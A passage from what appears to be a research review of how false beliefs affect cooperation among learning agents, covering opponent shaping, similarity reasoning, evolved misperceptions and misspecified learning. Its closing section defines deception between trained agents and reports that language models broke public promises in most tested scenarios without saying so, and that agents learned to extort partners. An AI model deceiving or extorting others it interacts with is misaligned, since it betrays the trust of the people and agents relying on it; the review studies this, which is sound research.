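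The payoffs make this threshold plausible. Until the partner reacts, exploiting a cooperator earns 2 more than cooperating. Afterwards, it earns 2 less in each period. If the partner starts defecting after one update, cooperating is better when η is above 0.52. If the partner takes two updates, cooperating is better only when η is above 0.85.

More accurate forecasts of the partner's next move therefore sped up defection, while forecasts of how the partner would change supported cooperation. But the probing agents could practise against a learning version of their partner before the real game, which agents that meet strangers would rarely be able to do.

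The surrounding population also mattered. Two ordinary Q-learners learned to cooperate consistently when they were randomly matched with each other and two tit-for-tat players, but Hyper-Q learners still defected against each other in this setting.

### Partners who are also shaping

In opponent shaping, an agent learns while accounting for how its own actions change what the other agent learns. A well-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take an ordinary learning step that improves the partner's own payoff, and adjusts its policy to influence that step.

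If the numbers A and B describe Alice's and Bob's policies, and V_A and V_B are their expected payoffs, Alice's update is

change in A = α × [ ∂V_A/∂A + η × ∂V_A/∂B × ∂²V_B/∂A∂B ]

Here α is Alice's learning rate and η is now the step size she attributes to Bob. The first term in the bracket is ordinary learning. The second multiplies what Alice gains from a change in Bob's policy by her influence on the direction of his learning.

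In a single round of the free-rider game, the second term is zero, because Bob gains 2 − g by defecting whatever Alice does. She can influence his learning only if the game repeats and she can react to him. Suppose she cooperates with probability c after he cooperates and d after he defects, while he cooperates with a fixed probability. With g = 1.8, his average payoff per round rises with his cooperation rate at a slope of

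1.8 × (c − d) − 0.2

If all the probabilities start at one half, the slope is −0.2 and Bob learns to defect. An ordinary learner in Alice's position would lower both c and d, since cooperating lowers her payoff by 0.2 each time. LOLA adds 3.24η to the gradient for c and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for d. With η = 0.1, the gradient is +0.22 for c and −0.42 for d, so Alice becomes more likely to return cooperation and less likely to forgive defection. Once c exceeds d by more than 11 percentage points, Bob gains by cooperating. Alice is moving towards tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents also learned tit-for-tat when they were trained together on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

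When Alice and Bob both use LOLA, each has a false model of the other. Alice assumes that Bob is simply following his own payoff, when he is also trying to shape her learning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that methods like LOLA often implicitly assume that the other agents don't take their partners' learning into account. This error does little harm in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because both agents learn to reciprocate.

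It can do harm in other games. Letcher and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, give an example that can be read as a pollution game. Alice chooses an output x and Bob an output y. Each earns 2 per unit of their own output and loses (x + y)² to pollution. If they produce equal amounts, a total of 0.5 is best and gives each a payoff of 0.25. Ordinary learners stop at a total of 1, where each earns nothing.

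LOLA agents pollute more because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary learner would cut its output by 0.2 in its next step if Alice raised hers by 1. Alice therefore raises her output, expecting Bob to cut his, but Bob is also a LOLA agent and does the same. Their total output settles at 1.25, where each loses about 0.31.

Alice could correct her model by assuming that Bob uses LOLA too. But if Bob uses LOLA, he assumes that Alice is an ordinary learner, so she would model him correctly while he still modeled her wrongly. If both keep correcting their assumptions, the cut each expects in the other's output goes from 0.2 to 0.16, then to 0.168, and converges to one sixth, where each predicts the other's response correctly. The agents then settle at a total of 1.2 and each loses 0.24, which is better than before but still worse than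 ordinary learning.

So false assumptions account for only part of the damage. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022), which trains update rules to be consistent with each other, supports this conclusion in general by proving that even consistent rules can move agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learners would keep. Consistent learners still found cooperative solutions in tests on several games, so cooperation through shaping doesn't seem to depend on misunderstanding the partner. They also converged over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA did. Letcher and colleagues propose keeping the false assumption but weakening the shaping term where it would pull agents away from a stable outcome.

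### Partners who resemble oneself

An agent can also predict a partner's choice by working out what it would do in the partner's place. Its own choice then becomes evidence about the partner's. Suppose Alice believes Bob will cooperate with probability c if she does and d if she doesn't. In a single round of the free-rider game with g = 1.8, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if c exceeds d by more than 11 percentage points.

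If Bob is an exact copy of Alice in the same situation, he makes the same choice she does, so his probability of cooperating is 100 percentage points higher when she cooperates than when she defects. Both earn 3.6 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Bob is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with hers, the difference is zero, and she earns 0.2 less by cooperating than by defecting.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose one partner in five is a copy of Alice and the rest always defect. Cooperating then earns her an average of 2.16, and defecting earns her 2. If only one partner in twenty is a copy, cooperating earns her 1.89 and defecting still earns her 2. If Alice believes the share is one in five when it is really one in twenty, she cooperates and earns an average of 0.11 less per round than she would by defecting. Correcting her belief would lead her to defect.

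Some philosophers think that even an accurate belief of this kind is no reason to cooperate. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and Alice's choice has no effect on her copy's. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which is cooperation when the other agent is a copy. Proponents of the two theories can agree on every probability and still disagree about what Alice should do, so evidential reasoning is not in itself miscalibration.

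Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of agents that reason evidentially. Each agent uses one model to predict everything, including its own future actions, so what it learns about itself can inform its predictions of others. According to the paper, similarities between agents arise in practice because several AI systems may be built on the same base model, or because agents may independently arrive at the same solution to a problem.

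The theory guarantees accurate predictions only if the agent's set of hypotheses includes the truth. This is hard to arrange when agents model each other. If Alice adds Bob's policy to her hypotheses, her own best policy may change. Bob then needs a new hypothesis about her, which may change his policy too. An agent that considers only partners with unchanging policies has a misspecified model of any partner that learns, so its predictions can become stale. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable set of hypotheses exists, but for idealized agents that consider every computable universe.

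Even these agents may keep false beliefs about similarity. The paper proves that they approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with others'. An equilibrium in which those beliefs match the true similarities requires further conditions. Suppose Alice always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player she mistakes for a copy of herself. He always cooperates too, so all her forecasts come true. She could discover her error only by defecting, because he would still cooperate in that round, while a copy would defect. If she instead mistook a player who always defects for a copy, she would discover her error immediately.

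The idealized agents also start out expecting other agents to be somewhat similar to them, because they give simpler hypotheses more weight and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. This expectation seems reasonable for agents built on the same model, but riskier for agents from rival developers.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested a more practical similarity assumption. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions. Since it cannot see the partner's rewards, it estimates them by putting itself in the partner's place and using its own Q-values:

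cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + w × Q(partner's predicted reply, own action)

The first action in each Q is that of the player whose payoff it estimates. The weight w sets how much the agent cares about its partner's payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these agents reached and sustained full cooperation across five runs. They also did so with different payoffs for the two players, so the agent's estimate of its partner's rewards doesn't have to be exact. Morri and colleagues argue that the players only need to have the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes.

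The agent did badly against a partner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It scored 0.7 a round, while the PPO agent scored 3.7. In this game, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

The agent would have cooperated even with better predictions, because its objective includes its partner's payoff. Suppose it correctly expects defection, considers only the current round, and weights its partner's payoff equally with its own (w = 1). Cooperating gives the agent 0 and its partner 4, for a total of 4, while defecting gives each of them 1, for a total of 2, so the agent cooperates.

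Morri and colleagues gave their agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated payoff instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its results fall short of what it would get from a partner that acted as it does. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. With this change, the agent and a PPO learner earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. The agent judges its partner against the assumption that the two act alike, and drops that assumption when the partner falls short.

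### Misjudging how many others contribute

In a large group, people often have to estimate how many others will contribute. *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks* (Santos, Levin and Vasconcelos, 2021) models what happens when these estimates are wrong. Random groups of 11 play a public-goods game in which contributing costs 1. If enough members contribute, everyone receives a benefit of 10 plus a share of the multiplied contributions. Individuals tend to switch to whichever action would give the higher payoff if their estimate of the number of contributors were right.

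When contributors exceed the required number, each member gains by contributing, so the game is closer to a Stag Hunt than to the free-rider game. With accurate perceptions, cooperation spreads to the whole population if it starts above a tipping point and otherwise dies out.

Suppose the tipping point is 60% cooperation and every agent's estimate of the cooperation rate is off by 20 percentage points. The population then tips towards full cooperation once 40% cooperate if everyone overestimates the rate, but only once 80% cooperate if everyone underestimates it. Overestimation therefore helps the group, and correcting it could cause cooperation to collapse.

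Errors can also differ between cooperators and defectors. Under *false consensus*, people overestimate how common their own behaviour is, so defectors now make the similarity assumption too. Cooperators keep cooperating as long as at least 40% of the population does, while defectors keep defecting until 80% cooperate. Between those levels nobody wants to change, and the population stays where it started. *False uniqueness* is the opposite error. In the same range, cooperators stop cooperating because they think they are too few, and defectors start because they think the group is about to succeed. This produces a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, which may leave many groups with fewer cooperators than they need.

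| Bias | Effect on the population | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone overestimates cooperation | Fewer cooperators are needed to tip it | Can reduce cooperation |
| Everyone underestimates cooperation | More cooperators are needed to tip it | Can increase cooperation |
| False consensus | Nobody changes over a middle range | Depends on which side of the true tipping point it is |
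| False uniqueness | Cooperators and defectors keep changing places | Depends on which side of the true tipping point it is |

Santos and colleagues confirmed the two deadlocks in simulations of 1,000 individuals who had fixed biases and did not learn from reward. The simulations therefore show the effects of a persistent error, but not whether joint training would produce one. Surveys have found such errors in people. For example, the public and political elites in China, the United States and Germany tend to underestimate how many others hold pro-climate views.

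### Knowing who the partner is

An agent that doesn't know what kind of partner it has must infer this from the partner's moves. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that such inference can lead to cooperation. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, the rewards were 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

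Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent whose probabilities of cooperating, in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, were drawn at random. The agents had recurrent networks that could remember the whole game, but they were not told which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other both under a standard model-free method and under Predictive Policy Improvement, a quite different method that trained a model to predict both players' moves and used it to simulate the next 15 rounds before each action.

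Weis and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. Agents ended up defecting when they met only other learners, and also when they still faced the mixed opponents but were told at the start of each game who they were playing. For fixed opponents, they were told the exact strategy.

An agent extorts its partner by playing so that the partner's best reply is to cooperate, while the agent takes most of the gains. Suppose Alice cooperates 60% of the time after Bob cooperates and never after he defects. If Bob always cooperates, he averages 0.2 a round and Alice averages 1.4. He would get nothing by always defecting, so he does better by cooperating, even though the split is unfair.

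Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt during a game, which leaves it open to extortion because a partner can steer it towards cooperating. To test this, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against fixed opponents only, then froze its network and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and the predictive agents ended up cooperating. The model-free agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

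Agents that know their opponent's identity from the start don't need to infer it during play, so their opponents have less opportunity to influence them. Uncertainty about the opponent is therefore useful, but it doesn't require a false belief. An agent that starts a game believing there is a 50% chance that its opponent is another learner is calibrated if half of its training opponents are learners. The same belief would be miscalibrated if the agent were later deployed only among learners.

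The predictive agents make explicit forecasts, which could be wrong. Weis and colleagues define a *predictive equilibrium* as a state in which each agent's model is the best available fit to the games that the agents' policies produce. They can't guarantee that one exists for ordinary networks, but they prove that a weaker, local version does, in which small adjustments no longer improve the fit. A model in that state could still make large errors, especially about moves that the agents rarely try.

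*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) also found that identifying opponents can reduce cooperation. In each round, 32 deep Q-learners each chose a partner for a prisoner's dilemma. They saw each candidate's last one, five or ten actions and, in some versions, its ID number. Each version had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

With one past action and no identity, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds and lasted. Adding identity reduced it to below 30% of interactions by the end. With identity and five or ten past actions, it was over 50%, not significantly different from the versions without identity.

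Son and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in how much each side has to learn. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it mostly meets the partner it has selected and only has to learn to exploit that one. Cooperators are popular partners and have to learn to retaliate against each defector separately. Longer histories let cooperators recognize defectors by their behaviour, so they can apply what they learn about one defector to others.

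Longer histories also delayed cooperation. Without identity information, cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to peak when agents saw five or ten past actions, twice as long as when they saw one. A single cooperative move doesn't show whether an agent would retaliate, so exploiting it is risky. A longer record helps defectors distinguish agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate, and defectors can keep finding agents to exploit until most cooperators have learned to retaliate.

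## Selection for errors that raise payoffs

Learning tends to correct a false belief when the agent's own experience contradicts it. Selection instead favours whatever raises payoffs, which is sometimes a false belief. The evidence comes from an evolutionary simulation and economic theory, in which agents inherit their errors or hold them from the start. None of these studies uses reinforcement learning.

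### Inherited mistakes about payoffs

Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated 500 agents on a random network in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma that paid 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. A lone cooperator got U and a lone defector got V. If cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, then on this scale

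U = −c/(b − c) and V = b/(b − c)

In a friendly environment, the benefit was 13/3 times the cost, so U was −0.3 and V was 1.3. In a competitive one, the benefit was 19/9 times the cost, so U was −0.9 and V was 1.9. The free-rider game with g = 1.8 is friendlier than either, with U = −0.125 and V = 1.125.

The agents never saw the true U and V. Each inherited its own version of the two numbers from its parent and kept it for life. It did learn about its partners, by estimating the probability p that a partner cooperates when it cooperates, and the probability q that a partner cooperates when it defects. Each estimate was the number of times partners had cooperated plus 1, divided by the number of rounds plus 2. The agent then cooperated if

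p + (1 − p)U > qV

One time in ten it did the opposite of what it intended, so that it gained experience of both actions.

In each cycle, agents played their neighbours and then a random 10% of them died. The neighbours of a dead agent competed to fill its place with their offspring, with chances proportional to the true payoffs they had earned in that cycle. Offspring inherited their parent's perceived payoffs, with a 5% chance of a small change. An average agent had about 30 interactions in its life.

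Kaznatcheev and colleagues ran each environment ten times for 2,000 cycles. In the friendly environment, most agents came to perceive a game in which cooperating was the only rational choice, and none perceived the prisoner's dilemma they were in. In the competitive environment, most agents perceived the prisoner's dilemma correctly, and cooperation was much rarer.

Suppose an agent in the friendly environment perceives U as 0.2 and V as 0.8, and thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It values cooperating at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and defecting at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it cooperates. With the true payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.35 and defecting 0.65.

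If Alice suddenly saw the true payoffs, she would defect and earn 0.3 more from each neighbour, or 0.9 more per cycle, a short-term advantage that Kaznatcheev and colleagues point out. Her neighbours would not retaliate, since cooperating looks better to them whatever she does. But her offspring would inherit her accurate perception and live next to her, so she and they would defect and earn nothing from each other. Agents who misperceive the game also live near their relatives, but they cooperate and earn 1 from each neighbour who shares their mistake.

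Much of the effect therefore comes from the network. Existing theory predicts that cooperation spreads on such a network if its benefit is more than three times its cost, and one of the two environments is above that threshold while the other is below it. The simulated agents always maximized their perceived payoffs, so they could inherit a tendency to cooperate only as a false belief. The simulation shows that selection can maintain a false belief when agents who share it tend to meet, but not that false beliefs would win if agents could also inherit cooperative strategies directly.

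### Quasi-magical thinking

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky introduced the term *quasi-magical thinking* in 1992 for acting as if one's choice could influence something it cannot, even if one doesn't believe that it can. For example, people cooperate more readily when they don't yet know what their partner has chosen.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues gave some agents an inherited version of this, related to the similarity assumptions in trained agents. After each round, such an agent records what its partner did and also what it would have done in the partner's place, which is simply what it did itself. Its estimates become

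p = (2n_CC + n_CD + 1) / (2n_CC + 2n_CD + 2)

q = (n_DC + 1) / (2n_DC + 2n_DD + 2)

Here n_CD is the number of rounds in which the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and the other counts are defined the same way. If partners cooperate half the time whatever the agent does, p approaches 0.75 and q approaches 0.25. An agent that knows the true payoffs of the friendly game then values cooperating at 0.675 and defecting at 0.325.

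When agents saw the true payoffs and only this habit could evolve, they cooperated significantly less in friendly environments than agents with evolved misperceptions. Their starting estimates may be part of the reason. A newborn agent sets both p and q to one half, so it defects. If all its neighbours cooperate, q stays at one half, and the agent keeps defecting until it cooperates by accident. That takes ten interactions on average, about a third of its life. The accident raises p to three quarters, which makes cooperating look slightly better than defecting, at 0.675 against 0.65. An agent that perceives U as 0.2 and V as 0.8 cooperates from birth.

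Kaznatcheev and colleagues also let the two traits evolve together. The switch from cooperation to defection was then closest to the point predicted by the theory. With misperceived payoffs alone, cooperation survived in somewhat more competitive games than the theory predicts.

### False beliefs as commitments

A false belief can also raise an agent's payoff by changing how others treat it. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) gives each player a bias, which is a rule that turns the other player's actual strategy into the strategy the player believes it to be. In a *biased-belief equilibrium*, each player does what is best given this belief, and neither could earn more by having a different bias, once both players have adjusted their actions to the change. The paper's main definition also requires that if the other player does more of something, the biased player never perceives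 less of it.

One of their examples is a price war between two firms at opposite ends of a street. Customers live evenly along it, and each buys from the firm with the lower total of price and travel cost. With a travel cost of 1 for the whole street and no production costs, a firm that charges s while its rival charges r earns

s × (r − s + 1)/2

as long as both firms have customers. Its best price is (r + 1)/2. Firms with accurate beliefs both charge 1 and earn 0.5 each.

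Now suppose each firm perceives a rival's price r as 2r − 1 if r is between 0.5 and 2, and perceives any higher price as 3. If both charge 2, each thinks the other is charging 3, and the best reply to 3 is 2. Each firm then earns 1, twice as much as before.

If one firm lost its bias, it would cut its price to 1.5 and at first earn 1.125. But its biased rival would perceive a price of r as 2r − 1, to which the best reply is r, so the rival would match the cut. The two would keep lowering their prices until both charged 1 and earned 0.5. A firm also wouldn't gain by raising its price above 2, because the rival would stay at 2 and take its customers. The bias therefore acts as a commitment to match price cuts, even though neither firm intends to threaten the other.

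The benefit is shared unevenly if one firm is more optimistic than the other. The more optimistic firm charges more and earns less than its rival. Heller and Winter compare wishful thinking in this game to a public good, since more of it helps both firms but costs most to the one that supplies it. (Customers pay for both firms' gains.)

They use *wishful thinking* to mean believing that the other player is acting more favourably towards you than it is. They find that it can be stable in two large classes of games, with different consequences. In the price war, each firm wants to raise its price when its rival does, so optimism raises both firms' profits. When firms choose quantities instead, each wants to produce less when its rival produces more. A firm that underestimates its rival's output therefore produces too much, and the rival cuts back.

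Suppose Alice and Bob each run a firm with no costs, and the price equals 1 minus their total output. If both have accurate beliefs, each produces one third and earns 1/9. If Alice believes that Bob will produce nothing, however much he actually produces, she produces one half, and his best reply is one quarter. She then earns 1/8 and he earns 1/16. Selection can favour an error that hurts the other player, and when both firms have such biases in equilibrium, their combined profits are lower than with accurate beliefs. Pessimism is stable in a less common class of games, in which the first player wants to do more when the second does more, but the second wants to do less when the first does more.

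Heller and Winter prove that false beliefs about the partner's play can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the partner does. This result doesn't apply to Kaznatcheev and colleagues' agents because their errors are about the payoffs. The result also depends on the exact form of the game, since adding a third action, withdrawing from the interaction, can make cooperation stable.

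### Whether others must notice

A commitment influences Bob only if he can tell that Alice is committed. Heller and Winter assume that players recognize an opponent with an unusual bias and learn how that opponent plays. They show that their results still hold if players recognize such opponents with probability close to 1, and that some hold even when recognition is rare. People might reveal their biases through the news they follow, their ideology or their personality.

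The same mathematics describes delegation. An owner with accurate beliefs chooses a biased agent to play for it, and the opposing agent can see the bias. This is perhaps the more natural reading for software, since companies already choose and test their agents. An agent's published code or long record of play could make its bias visible. (Compte's owners, who choose a bonus for cooperating, face a similar choice.)

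Misperceiving agents in Kaznatcheev and colleagues' network don't need to recognize other agents to benefit, because their neighbours tend to share the error. A false belief can't provide an advantage if the population mixes at random, nobody recognizes anyone, and everybody plays the same game. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) explains that everyone then faces the same mix of opponents. An agent that knows the game and how others play already chooses the best reply to that mix, so an agent with a wrong model can at most equal its payoff.

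### When a wrong model displaces a correct one

Heller and Winter allow almost any bias and don't explain why experience fails to remove it. He and Libgober study agents that learn from data using a misspecified model, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. Each agent adopts the hypothesis that best fits its experience and acts on it. A small group with one model enters a population with another, and it can spread if it earns more.

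In their main example, firms choose quantities as above, but the price also varies at random. Entrants think each unit of output lowers the price by only half as much as it really does. They don't know what the price would be at zero output, so they estimate it from the prices they see.

When an entrant meets a correct firm, the entrant produces one half and the correct firm produces one quarter, so the average price is 0.25. The entrant concludes that the price at zero output is 0.625, because 0.625 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.25. If this belief were true, producing one half would be best. The entrant's two errors together give the correct average price, so more of the same data would never correct either of them. The entrant earns 1/8, compared with the 1/9 that correct firms earn from each other.

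The error raises profit only if it is small enough. An entrant that thinks output lowers the price by only a quarter as much as it does would produce two thirds and earn 1/9, no more than a firm with correct beliefs would earn. With a larger error, it would earn less.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), describes a prisoner's dilemma as an investment game. Alice and Bob each invest 1 or 2 units. Each unit earns an average return equal to their total investment, and investing 2 units has an extra cost. If that cost is 5.5, which satisfies the paper's conditions, each player gets an average of 2 when both invest 1 unit and 2.5 when both invest 2 units. If only one invests 2 units, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 3.

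A correct agent always invests little. The entrants wrongly believe that the return on each unit is b times total investment minus 6, and they estimate b from experience. (The true value of b is 1, with nothing to subtract.) What they come to believe depends on whom they meet:

- When entrants are rare, they mostly meet correct agents, invest 2 against their 1, and see a return of 3. They infer that b is 3. They expect 0.5 from investing a lot and 0 from investing little, so they continue, although investing little would really earn 2.
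- When entrants are common, they mostly meet each other, invest 2 each, and see a return of 4. They infer that b is 2.5. They think that cutting their investment would reduce their payoff from 2.5 to 1.5, when it would really raise it to 3. Against a correct agent, though, they now expect to lose less by investing little, so they do.

Average payoffs when one group makes up nearly the whole population are:

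| | Nearly all agents have the correct model | Nearly all agents have the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the correct model | 2 | 2 |
| Agent with the wrong model | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Agents with the same wrong model thus cooperate unconditionally when they are rare and only with each other when they are common. The model could persist once established but couldn't spread from a few agents that meet others at random. It also depends on the entrants being able to identify correct agents. If they couldn't, they would invest a lot against correct agents too, and a correct agent among the entrants would earn 3.

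Entrants might become established if they meet each other more often than chance. In another example, He and Libgober describe agents who cooperate because they accept a hypothesis that greatly overstates the reward from mutual cooperation, though it correctly predicts what happens when they cooperate with a defector. These agents outperform agents with correct beliefs only if between 25% and about 56% of their meetings are with each other. Below that range, defectors exploit them too often. Above it, they cooperate with each other often enough to learn that the reward is smaller than predicted, and they abandon the hypothesis.

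Learning within a wrong model can also be more useful than holding one fixed false belief. A fixed belief that helps in one game may hurt in another, but agents who learn can settle on a different false belief in each. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games and entrants who have an *illusion of control*, meaning they think their results depend only on their own actions. These entrants earn an average of 0.40, while agents with the correct model earn 0.35 when matched with each other. No single fixed belief was certain to beat the correct model in that example.

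### Overconfident partners

Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, study two partners on a joint project who each overestimate their own ability and never revise that opinion. They therefore blame disappointing results on the project and conclude that it is worse than it is.

In one version, Alice's average payoff from efforts e_A and e_B is

(e_A + k × e_B) × φ + a + λ × e_A × e_B − c × e_A²

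Here φ is the quality of the project, a is her ability, k measures how much Bob's effort helps her, λ measures how much their efforts help each other, and c sets the penalty for effort. Suppose k and λ are 1, c is 2 and the true quality is 6. Partners with accurate beliefs each choose an effort of 2 and earn 20, leaving out ability, which is the same in every case.

If Alice overestimates her ability by 4.5 while both work at this level, she receives 4.5 less than she expects. She explains the shortfall by lowering her estimate of the project's quality, φ, by 4.5/4, or about 1.1. She then works less, because effort seems less worthwhile on a poor project. When she works less, each point of quality adds less to the result, so she must lower her estimate further to explain the same shortfall. If Bob's effort stays at 2, her estimate settles at about 4.8.

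But Bob is making the same mistake. As he works less, Alice's effort becomes less productive, so she blames the project even more. Both end up estimating the quality at 4.5, choosing an effort of 1.5 and earning about 15.8. Ba and Gindin call this mutually reinforcing learning. They also describe projects in which the partners' efforts substitute for each other, and there one partner's adjustments reduce the other's error.

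Overconfidence can help both partners if they put more effort into a project they think is poor. Their engineers, for instance, may work harder to make up for what seems a weak idea. Each partner's work benefits the other, so without any bias both do too little, and a bias that slightly raises effort can leave both better off. In the numerical example, effort seems more worthwhile on a good project, so underconfidence is the useful error. If each partner underestimated their ability by 7.5, they would overestimate the project's quality at 7.5, raise their effort to 2.5 and earn about 23.8.

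These gains don't require one partner to recognize the other's bias, because each responds to the other's effort. However, Ba and Gindin don't examine whether selection would produce these biases. A bias that helps both partners could still help the less biased one more, as in the price war.

### From evolution to training

Most training doesn't select among agents in this way. Gradient methods follow each agent's own reward and usually don't account for how the others will respond. In the price war, suppose both firms charge 2. If the rival's price is fixed, a firm's profit falls at a rate of 0.5 as it raises its price slightly, so a gradient learner lowers its price. If the rival matches any small price change below 2, the firm's profit falls at a rate of 0.5 as it lowers its price. Selection would instead act on profits after the rival has responded, which opponent shaping is meant to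 anticipate.

The network simulation has a similar gap. If Alice learned from her own rewards, she would find that defecting earns 0.3 more from every neighbour. But selection compares her with agents who have different neighbours, and a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 3 per cycle while a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing. Alice can't make that comparison from her own rewards while her neighbours' behaviour stays the same.

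Reward would also correct many of these beliefs directly. Kaznatcheev and colleagues' agents never compared the payoffs they perceived with those they received, whereas a Q-learner does this after every round. An error can last longer in an agent that plans with a learned model that cannot represent the truth. The entrant in He and Libgober's paper predicts the average price correctly, so training it to predict prices better wouldn't necessarily remove its error. But if it adjusted its output directly to raise profit, it would cut production from one half towards three eighths, because producing three eighths would earn about 0.141 instead of 0.125 against a rival producing one quarter.

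Population-based training combines gradient learning with evolutionary selection. Developers train many agents in parallel with gradient methods and periodically replace low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones. They also make small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each agent learns from its own reward between comparisons, while selection acts on scores that reflect how other agents respond to it.

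A useful false belief would have to survive that learning. It would be most likely to survive in something the gradient doesn't change, such as a fixed assumption in a world model, much as the simulated agents' perceived payoffs stayed fixed for life. It would also have to raise the scores that developers compare, which depends heavily on who plays whom. Suppose 90% of a population cooperates in the free-rider game with g = 1.8. If agents meet at random, cooperators average 3.42 a round and defectors 3.62, so copying the best scorers spreads defection. If each agent plays only copies of itself, cooperators earn 3.6 and defectors earn 2, so copying the best scorers spreads cooperation.

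These predictions follow from the theory, but the evolutionary and economic studies above don't test them on trained agents. The case for selection seems strongest when developers repeatedly choose whole agents based on long interactions with other agents that respond to them. It is weakest for a single training run in which each agent follows its own reward.

### A false belief or a preference?

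An agent that evolves to cooperate may have a false belief about the payoffs or prefer to cooperate. For example, the agent that perceives U as 0.2 and V as 0.8 thinks cooperating yields 0.2 more than defecting, whether its partner cooperates (1 against 0.8) or defects (0.2 against 0).

Another agent knows the true payoffs, −0.3 and 1.3, but gets satisfaction worth 0.5 from cooperating. If its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 1.5 to it and defecting is worth 1.3. If its partner defects, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting is worth 0. Cooperating is again better by 0.2 in both cases. As long as the two agents think their partner's choice doesn't depend on theirs, they will always make the same decision.

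Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that the inherited payoffs could represent misperceptions or emotional biases such as a dislike of inequality. Likewise, He and Libgober note that a model containing only one hypothesis is equivalent to a preference. So although the title of the Kaznatcheev paper refers to delusions, its simulation would give the same results if agents had evolved to care about cooperating. The simulation is evidence that selection can favour a disposition to cooperate, but this disposition counts as a false belief only under one interpretation.

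Evidence other than the choice itself can distinguish the mistaken agent from the one that likes cooperating. If asked to forecast the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, the mistaken agent would say 0.8 and the other would say 1.3. Showing them the true payoffs should change the mistaken agent's behaviour, if it can learn, but not the other's. How behaviour changes with the population can also help distinguish them. He and Libgober prove that two groups with fixed beliefs or preferences can't show the investment game's reversal, in which each group does better when it is common.

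Whether a trained agent counts as miscalibrated can depend on which reward a researcher compares its predictions with. Suppose population-based training selects a setting that adds 0.5 to an agent's reward each time it cooperates. The agent's Q-values may then predict this modified reward accurately but overstate the game's original payoffs for cooperating. Judged by the modified reward, the agent is well calibrated and has a preference for cooperating. It is overoptimistic about cooperation relative to the original payoffs, and more experience under the same training setting wouldn't correct this.

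## Agents that learn to mislead each other

The false beliefs described so far come from an agent's own data, starting values or inherited assumptions. Other agents can also cause them. Bob may act in a way that leads Alice to overestimate how often he contributes, and he may keep doing it because it increases his reward. The evidence comes from one experiment with jointly trained agents, a review, and several experiments with language models, most of which varied the prompts rather than the training.

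### What counts as deception

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) uses Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", and also includes hiding one's intentions. For trained agents, this means that Bob deceives Alice if his behaviour makes one of her beliefs less accurate and he gains as a result. When Bob secretly left fish in the water, he led Alice to overestimate how fast the stock regrew, but this was not deception because he ended up with fewer fish.

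This definition doesn't mention intent because learning can produce deception without it. If a signal that misleads Alice raises Bob's payoff, his Q-value for sending it goes up, even if nothing inside Bob represents what Alice believes. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which teams of robots competing for food evolved signals that misled their rivals. Language models may also deceive without stating an intention to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke public promises in about 57% of scenarios, and that most of the models never acknowledged in words that they were breaking them.

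Intent may still matter for predicting what an agent will do next. An agent that plans to mislead could find new ways to do it in a new game, whereas one that has only learned to send a signal that increases its reward might not.

### When a false promise pays

Bob can gain by deceiving Alice only if she relies on what he says or does and he wants her to act differently than she would if she knew the truth. He has no reason to mislead her if their interests coincide, and she has no reason to listen if their interests are completely opposed. In a social dilemma, their interests partly coincide, so Alice has some reason to listen even though Bob has some reason to lie.

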